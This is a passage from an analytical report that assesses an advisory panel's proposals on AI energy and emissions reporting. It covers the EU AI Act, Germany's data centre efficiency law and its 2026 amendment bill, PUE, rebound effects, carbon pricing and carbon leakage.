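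The usual objection to publishing separate figures is that they reveal trade secrets, since a model's energy use on a known task gives competitors a clue to its size. Gupta and colleagues accept this, but say in their summary that the need for data outweighs the potential competitive disadvantage. In the body of the report, they say only that it isn't clear the disadvantage outweighs the need. They don't estimate the commercial damage in either place, so they have supported only the weaker claim.

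Google's publication of a median figure for Gemini prompts shows that at least one large company can accept some disclosure. But a median over all traffic reveals less about a particular model than a result on a standard task would, so it is limited evidence that companies could accept reporting such results. Google's example also shows the limits of voluntary disclosure, since each company chooses which figure to publish and how to calculate it. The panel says that published figures are too poorly documented to be reliable. This is a fair description of the figures as a group, but it is harsh on Google, which published its method.

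Audits would address a different worry, that companies understate their energy use. The panel suggests building on the Code's outside checks of model safety and on the audits in Germany's energy efficiency law for data centres. The safety checks apply only to the most powerful models, so someone would have to decide whether environmental audits should cover less powerful ones too.

That decision affects firms' costs. Revolve's *Energy Costs Remain Out of Sight in the AI Act* (2025) describes a dispute between people who want sustainability rules in the Act and others who warn that such rules could slow innovation and burden small providers. For companies that run their own servers, metering should cost little compared with computing. An audit is a fixed expense, so it burdens small firms more. The panel proposes audits only for general-purpose models, which would spare most of the German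 manufacturers whose specialised models it wants to promote. A small company that releases a general-purpose model would still have to pay for an audit, but a size threshold would solve most of that problem.

### Reporting the effects of applications

The panel revised the 2021 comment's proposal on application effects. Kaack and her colleagues had wanted the provider of a high-risk system to describe the system's expected effect on emissions. Gupta and colleagues would instead require this of deployers, the organisations that use the system, by adding it to their duties in Article 26. Deployers would have to describe, at least in words, the effects on greenhouse gases and water. This is sensible because a company that sells forecasting software may not know whether its customer runs a wind farm or an oil field.

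Kaack also supported such reporting in *The EU AI Act for True Environmental Accountability*, a 2025 policy brief from the European technology policy committee of the ACM, an association of computer scientists. The panel's report cites the brief as another call to include application effects in the Act and lists its authors as Hacker, Alder, Ebert, Herbrich, Knowles, Kaack and Saucedo. A library record omits Kaack, but she and Hacker both signed the panel's report and should know who wrote the brief. Because the authors overlap, these repeated calls come largely from the same small group.

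A written description is easier to produce than a number, but it also makes evasion easy. A deployer could describe efficiency gains favourably and leave out the extra production they allow, and nobody could show from the description alone that it was wrong.

The larger problem is which systems the duty would cover. The high-risk list includes hiring, education, policing and the safety of critical infrastructure, but not oil exploration. An employer would have to describe the probably negligible climate effects of software that ranks job applicants, while an oil company could use AI to find new deposits without reporting anything. Counting climate effects in the high-risk classification, as requested in the 2021 comment, would address this, but the panel's recommendations do not repeat the request. Without that change, the Article 26 proposal would miss many of the applications that worry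 Kaack most.

The panel also suggests that organisations deploying public-facing models report what share of use falls into different categories, and that a central database track the shares over time. It cites Anthropic's reports on how people use its Claude models at work as an example. Such data would show how much AI the oil and gas industry uses, but not how much extra oil it finds as a result. They also would not cover specialised software that a company runs for itself. The panel wants governments to fund research that turns the data into estimates for whole sectors, and to run pilot projects with companies willing to assess their own effects. Because so little is known about application effects, it would make sense to run the pilots before writing a legal duty.

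### Public purchasing and the right to an efficient model

Governments could change their purchasing criteria without amending the AI Act. The panel recommends that public bodies favour suppliers that meet efficiency standards, buy renewable energy and report their emissions publicly. A ministry could require energy data in a tender, and any company that wanted the contract would have to supply them, regardless of the Act's confidentiality rules. This works only if the company values the contract more than keeping the data secret. A single German agency has little leverage over the largest AI providers, but many governments using the same criteria would have more.

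The panel also proposes requiring platforms to let users default to the most energy-efficient model that can handle the type of content they need, such as text or images. The AI Energy Score's star ratings could be used to classify models by efficiency. Reasoning would be off until the user switched it on, and the switch would show the higher energy use. Users would also be able to turn off generative AI in products such as search engines and email programs.

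The panel compares this with the Digital Services Act, the EU law that requires very large platforms to offer recommendations that don't rely on profiling. The panel says platforms have made that option cumbersome and reset users' choices, so the right has had little effect in practice. This supports the panel's demand for persistent defaults, but it also suggests that enforcement would take continual effort.

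The proposal gives too little weight to the quality of answers. The most efficient model that can produce text may be very small, and a user who gets a poor answer may ask three more times or switch to a large model. Turning reasoning off also suits a chatbot better than an agent that has to plan. Gupta and colleagues concede that users might choose less efficiently than software that sends each query to a suitable model, and they would drop the "reasoning off" default if studies showed that such routing saved significantly more energy. Those studies would need measurements of the energy large commercial models use for inference, which providers do not have to report.

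## What data centres should report and pay for

The AI Act regulates AI models and systems, but not the data centres that run them. Data centres report under separate energy laws, which treat a server running a chatbot the same as one storing emails. Gupta and colleagues, the advisory panel, want operators to report far more than these laws require and to pay the full carbon price for their electricity. The German government wants to loosen several of the existing duties.

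### What European and German law require

The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive, revised in 2023, requires operators of larger data centres to report each year how much computing equipment they have installed, how much energy and water they use, and their use of waste heat and renewable electricity. The requirement applies from 500 kilowatts (kW) of computing equipment, according to slides by the supplier Data Center Group (2024). In *Carbon leakage in AI-driven data center growth*, a study for the German Environment Agency, Schmid, Coroamă and colleagues (2025) expected the scheme to produce totals for each EU country but no separate figure for AI.

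Germany's Energy Efficiency Act of November 2023 covers smaller sites, from 300 kW of connected power, and also sets limits, including one on power usage effectiveness (PUE). PUE is a data centre's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. The ideal is 1.0, where no energy goes to cooling or other overhead. Operators must also send data to a national register and tell customers how much energy they use, as the efficiency initiative IEEKN (2024) explains.

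In June 2026 the government sent parliament a bill that would cut most rules back to the EU minimum (*Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Beschleunigung der Umsetzung der Energieeffizienzrichtlinie*, 2026). The law firm Gleiss Lutz compares several of the old and new limits in *Data centre update*.

| Rule | Current act | June 2026 bill |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest site covered | 300 kW of connected power | 500 kW of computing equipment |
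| PUE of sites opened before July 2026 | 1.5 from July 2027, 1.3 from July 2030 | 1.6 and 1.4 from the same dates |
| PUE of newer sites | 1.2 within two years of opening | 1.2 within four years |
| Waste heat that newer sites must reuse | 10%, rising to 20% for sites opened from July 2028 | Same shares, more exemptions |
| 100% renewable electricity | From 2027 | From 2030 |
| Telling customers their energy use | Required | Dropped |

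The size threshold would rise by more than the difference between the two numbers, because a site with 500 kW of computing equipment draws 750 kW in total at a PUE of 1.5.

The bill would also limit what the public can see. Operators could withhold trade secrets from publication, and without their consent the authorities could release the reported data only in aggregated and anonymised form. The authorities could still share data with researchers, but researchers would have no right to demand it. AlgorithmWatch (2026), a group that studies the social effects of automated systems, had argued in April that data should continue to be published for each data centre. The panel calls for "public" disclosure but would accept aggregated figures as a minimum if independent auditors could see the rest.

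Dropping the duty to give customers these figures may do more damage, because companies that rent space for their servers need them to report their own emissions.

Germany is late in adopting the revised directive. The European Commission opened infringement proceedings in November 2025 against every member state except Czechia, according to LobbyControl, which tracks lobbying in Germany. The Bundestag first debated the bill in late September 2026. Oder (2026) reported in *Anhörung zum Energieeffizienzgesetz* that environmental groups and industry disagreed sharply before the committee hearing in October. The bill was still in dispute late that month.

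### What PUE leaves out

Suppose a data centre has a computing load of 10 megawatts (MW) and a PUE of 1.6. It draws 16 MW, of which 6 MW goes to cooling, power conversion and other overhead. The operator then doubles the computing load to 20 MW and installs better cooling, which lowers the PUE to 1.2. The site now draws 24 MW, so its electricity use has risen by half even though its PUE has improved. From July 2027, the current German limit for older sites would rule out the original site but allow the expanded one.

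PUE also does not measure how efficiently the computing equipment runs, although this equipment uses most of the electricity in a data centre built for AI. Electricity used by an idle server counts the same as electricity used by one doing useful work. The ratio can even get worse when an operator saves energy. If new servers do the same work with 8 MW instead of 10 MW, and overhead falls only from 2 MW to 1.8 MW, PUE rises from 1.2 to about 1.23 although the site draws 18% less electricity.

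Gupta and colleagues would keep PUE but want data centres to report absolute consumption alongside it. This is sensible because the ratio is still a fair test of the cooling system.

### The rebound effect

The panel expects better efficiency to lead to more computing. It argues that developers put the savings into larger models, more frequent retraining and wider use. This is a rebound effect, as with self-driving cars. An ordinary rebound cancels only part of the saving. Jevons' paradox, which the panel equates with the rebound effect, is the extreme case in which total consumption ends up higher than before.

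Google and Microsoft's combined energy use grew from 17.5 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2018 to 48 TWh in 2023, by Schmid and colleagues' count. Growth alone doesn't prove a rebound, because demand for AI would have risen anyway. In the example above, the additional 10 MW of computing is a rebound only if better cooling caused it.

A lower PUE may not cause a large rebound, because it would save developers little money. Schmid and colleagues cite an estimate that energy made up 6% of the cost of developing GPT-4. Lowering PUE from 1.6 to 1.2 cuts the electricity needed for a given amount of computing by a quarter, which would have lowered that total cost by about 1.5%. Few developers would train a bigger model because of that. More efficient chips and models, however, can reduce almost the whole cost of an answer, so they could plausibly cause a large rebound.

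Scarce grid connections can also cause a rebound, even when electricity is a minor cost. A site limited to 16 MW can run 10 MW of computing at a PUE of 1.6, or 13.3 MW at 1.2. If better cooling lowers the PUE from 1.6 to 1.2 and customers are queuing for capacity, the operator will run a third more computing and the site will still draw 16 MW.

### What the panel wants operators to report

Gupta and colleagues say that operators often report how a site was designed to perform instead of how it performed. They want figures validated over twelve months of operation. In their summary, they ask for these rather than design estimates, but in the body of the report they ask for both. Reporting both is better, because the gap between them shows how much capacity is unused.

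An earlier ministry draft of the German bill would have judged new buildings by their design PUE, and AlgorithmWatch objected. The cabinet's version went back to annual averages from operation, which brought the government close to the panel's position on this point.

Utilisation rates for each site and server would show whether operators need new buildings or could use existing ones better. They matter most in co-location, where a company runs the building and rents space and power to customers who bring their own servers. Customers may reserve more power than they use, and the operator has to request the reserved amount from the grid company. If ten customers each reserve 2 MW and use 0.7 MW, the grid company must plan for 20 MW to supply 7 MW. The panel therefore wants customers to report both the power they use and the amount in their contracts.

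Reporting at shorter intervals would show peaks in demand and the sources of electricity at each hour, which an annual total does not. German law requires data centres to use renewable electricity only on balance over a period, so an operator can buy enough solar power to match its annual consumption and still rely on gas plants at night.

Regulators could use separate figures for training and inference to see which kind of use is driving demand and to check what model providers report under the AI Act. The panel would exempt operators who can't see what their customers' machines are doing, such as those running co-location sites. But it also says that German data centres are predominantly co-location sites, so the exemption could cover much of the German market.

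A co-location operator can meter the power it delivers to a customer's racks, but it generally can't tell whether the servers are training a model, answering users or sitting idle. It also may not know when the customer bought the chips. Putting the duty to report this information on whoever runs the servers would address the problem. The bill is a starting point, since it would require them to help the data centre operator meet its reporting duties. Cloud companies that rent out their own servers would still face a similar problem with some of their customers.

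The panel also wants outside auditors to verify Scope 2 and Scope 3 emissions. For a data centre, Scope 3 includes emissions from making chips and constructing the building. Efficient new chips can lower Scope 2 emissions but raise Scope 3 emissions if the operator replaces its hardware more often. To make this visible, the panel wants data centres to report how often they replace hardware and how much electronic waste they produce. It also wants new efficiency tests for AI chips, because the benchmark in EU rules for servers was designed for general-purpose machines.

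Gupta and colleagues ask operators to report how much water they evaporate or otherwise don't return to its source, and how much they need on the day of peak demand. Many sites draw large volumes only in the hottest weather, when local supplies may be short. The panel also proposes reducing paperwork by having authorities use public weather data to calculate how much cooling the local climate requires. Operators currently report this figure themselves, and much of what they submit is unusable.

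### Carbon prices and new renewable capacity

Data centres in the EU already pay for carbon indirectly. Under the EU's emissions trading system, power plants must buy an allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, and they pass some of the cost on in electricity prices. Governments can compensate certain energy-intensive industries for this added cost. AI computing was not among them when Schmid and colleagues wrote, so the panel is mainly asking Germany and the EU not to create a new exception. It would allow one only under very strict conditions on efficiency, renewable electricity and waste heat.

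Gupta and colleagues prefer a price to efficiency standards for models because a price can apply immediately in a field that changes quickly. They warn that cheap electricity during a construction boom could leave wasteful buildings in use for decades. They say operators can "easily" avoid carbon prices by signing contracts with renewable producers. That is too optimistic, since a wind farm that could sell at the market price has little reason to offer a long-term discount. Such a contract mostly protects the buyer from future price rises.

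The panel's second demand is additionality, which would require AI companies and data centre operators to bring about new renewable capacity to cover their extra electricity use. If a data centre buys the whole output of an existing wind farm, it can report clean electricity while other customers get more of theirs from gas and coal. The German act doesn't prevent this. Because the EU caps total emissions from its power plants, new demand there mainly makes allowances and clean electricity more expensive for everyone else. This is consistent with the panel's aim of preserving renewable supply for industry, transport and housing.

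The panel also wants data centre owners to pay for additional grid infrastructure. There is little evidence that households are paying for it now. The panel found no clear sign of this in Germany, and it cites a 25.9% rise in Irish household electricity prices from 2024 to 2025 without separating data centres from other causes. The principle is still reasonable, because households would otherwise share the risk that an expected data centre never uses its connection.

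In the same part of the report, Gupta and colleagues remark that carbon pricing makes "many reporting and accounting obligations obsolete". They don't say which ones, although they call for more obligations over the preceding several pages. The remark holds for one narrow purpose, charging for emissions. If power plants measure their emissions and pay for them, a government doesn't need each data centre to calculate the same emissions again.

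But a grid company can't use a carbon price to predict when demand will peak, and a customer can't use it to find out which model uses less energy. It also doesn't address water use, chips made outside Europe, or European users' queries that run on American servers. And it is a weak incentive. Schmid and colleagues estimate that the rise in carbon prices between 2018 and 2021 increased German data centres' electricity costs by at most 11%. Electricity makes up no more than a third of a data centre's total cost, so the effect on the total was under 4%. A carbon price with so small an effect could supplement most of the panel's reporting proposals, but not replace them.

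### Do carbon prices drive data centres abroad?

Companies might respond to a carbon price by moving to countries without one, which economists call carbon leakage. The consultancy INFRAS and the Roegen Centre for Sustainability studied this for the German Environment Agency and finished in December 2024. The authors, not the agency, are responsible for the study's content. Kaack, who is a member of the panel that cites the study, is the sixth of eight authors in the recommended citation.

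Schmid and colleagues first estimated how much computing could move elsewhere. They put AI's electricity use in 2024 at 43 TWh, divided equally between training and inference, and assumed that 60% of training and 40% of inference could move, a total of 21.5 TWh. But work can move only if chips elsewhere are free, and the experts they interviewed said that AI chips were at least 80% busy, which left room for only 8.6 TWh. For 2028 they estimated a limit of 60.8 TWh.

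The study acknowledges that these figures are ceilings based on assumptions. It gives 138 TWh of movable computing for 2028, but its stated assumptions yield 120 TWh, apparently because the shares of training and inference were swapped. This error does not affect the 60.8 TWh limit, because that limit depends on free chips.

The paper then considers whether companies would want to move, drawing on economic theory, earlier research on other industries and the interviews. It roughly calculates that data centres in Germany spent about €2 billion on electricity in 2022, of which some €220 million came from the rise in carbon prices. The same electricity would have cost about €0.75 billion in the United States. The rise in carbon prices explains less than a fifth of that difference, so an operator looking for cheap power had much stronger reasons to leave. Even so, one expert reported no major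 move of co-location customers out of Europe during the energy crisis of 2022 and 2023. Companies cared more about getting capacity quickly and could pass higher costs on to customers.

Gupta and colleagues cite the study for a "small" risk of leakage. The news service Clean Energy Wire headlined its article *AI growth in EU could lead to higher emissions abroad*, but also reported that leakage was currently moderate. The study calls leakage both "moderate" and "rather limited", and finds long-term shifts in investment "more plausible" than short-term shifts of work. So the panel is roughly right about the near term but too reassuring about the long term.

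The headline concerns a different problem, which is that most new AI data centres are being built in the United States and China, where carbon prices are low or absent. Their emissions will rise even if no company is relocating to avoid a European carbon price. Schmid and colleagues treat this growth separately from leakage and consider it a serious concern.

### The case for fewer duties

The study examined only the cost of emissions trading, so it can't be used to assess German operators' most common complaint, which is about efficiency rules. Bitkom (2026), the German digital industry's association, argues that the act goes far beyond EU law and contradicts the government's own digital strategy. Microsoft's *Das KI-Innovations-Momentum für Deutschland nutzen* proposes changes to the act to make Germany more attractive for data centres. The government expects its whole bill, which also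 covers other industries, to save businesses about €760 million a year.

Operators have a good argument against relying on PUE alone. Gleiss Lutz points out that the ratio depends partly on how customers use their servers, which a co-location operator can influence only through contracts. Bitkom likewise says PUE is too narrow to be the only measure and wants regulators to consider utilisation, reliability and cooling. The panel agrees that PUE is too narrow, but concludes that operators should report more.

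Rules on waste heat are harder to settle because sites with enough grid capacity often have no heating network nearby. The bill would exempt an operator whose cost-benefit analysis shows that a connection isn't viable. Gupta and colleagues reject exceptions based on location and would rather restrict where companies can build, since waste heat can replace fossil fuels in homes and factories. Their rule would be simple to enforce, but it could push new sites towards cities such as Frankfurt, where data centres already used nearly 30% of the electricity in 2022. An exemption with independent checks of the analysis seems the better compromise.

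Critics object to the bill's direction as much as to its details. The research institute Öko-Institut welcomed an update of the act but said the ministry's draft would encourage industry to be less careful with energy. Burtscher (2026), in *Wie die Bundesregierung die Regulierung von Rechenzentren aushöhlt*, accuses the government of giving in to the large technology companies. Neither objection shows that every existing limit is worth its cost. But Bitkom itself accepts that the reporting duties come from EU law, so the argument for returning to the EU minimum does not support dropping them.

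The other demand is for faster grid connections, which data centres wait a long time to get. Germany is reforming its first-come, first-served system for connecting applicants. The panel warns against moving data centres ahead of wind farms, batteries and vehicle chargers, which the energy transition needs. The Greens have proposed giving especially efficient and sustainable data centres preference in the queue as an incentive, according to Deutscher Bundestag's *Grüne verlangen Umsetzung der EU-Energieeffizienzrichtlinie* (2026). Operators can provide only design figures before a site is built, so the grid company would need a way to penalise those whose first year of measured data fell short of what they had promised.
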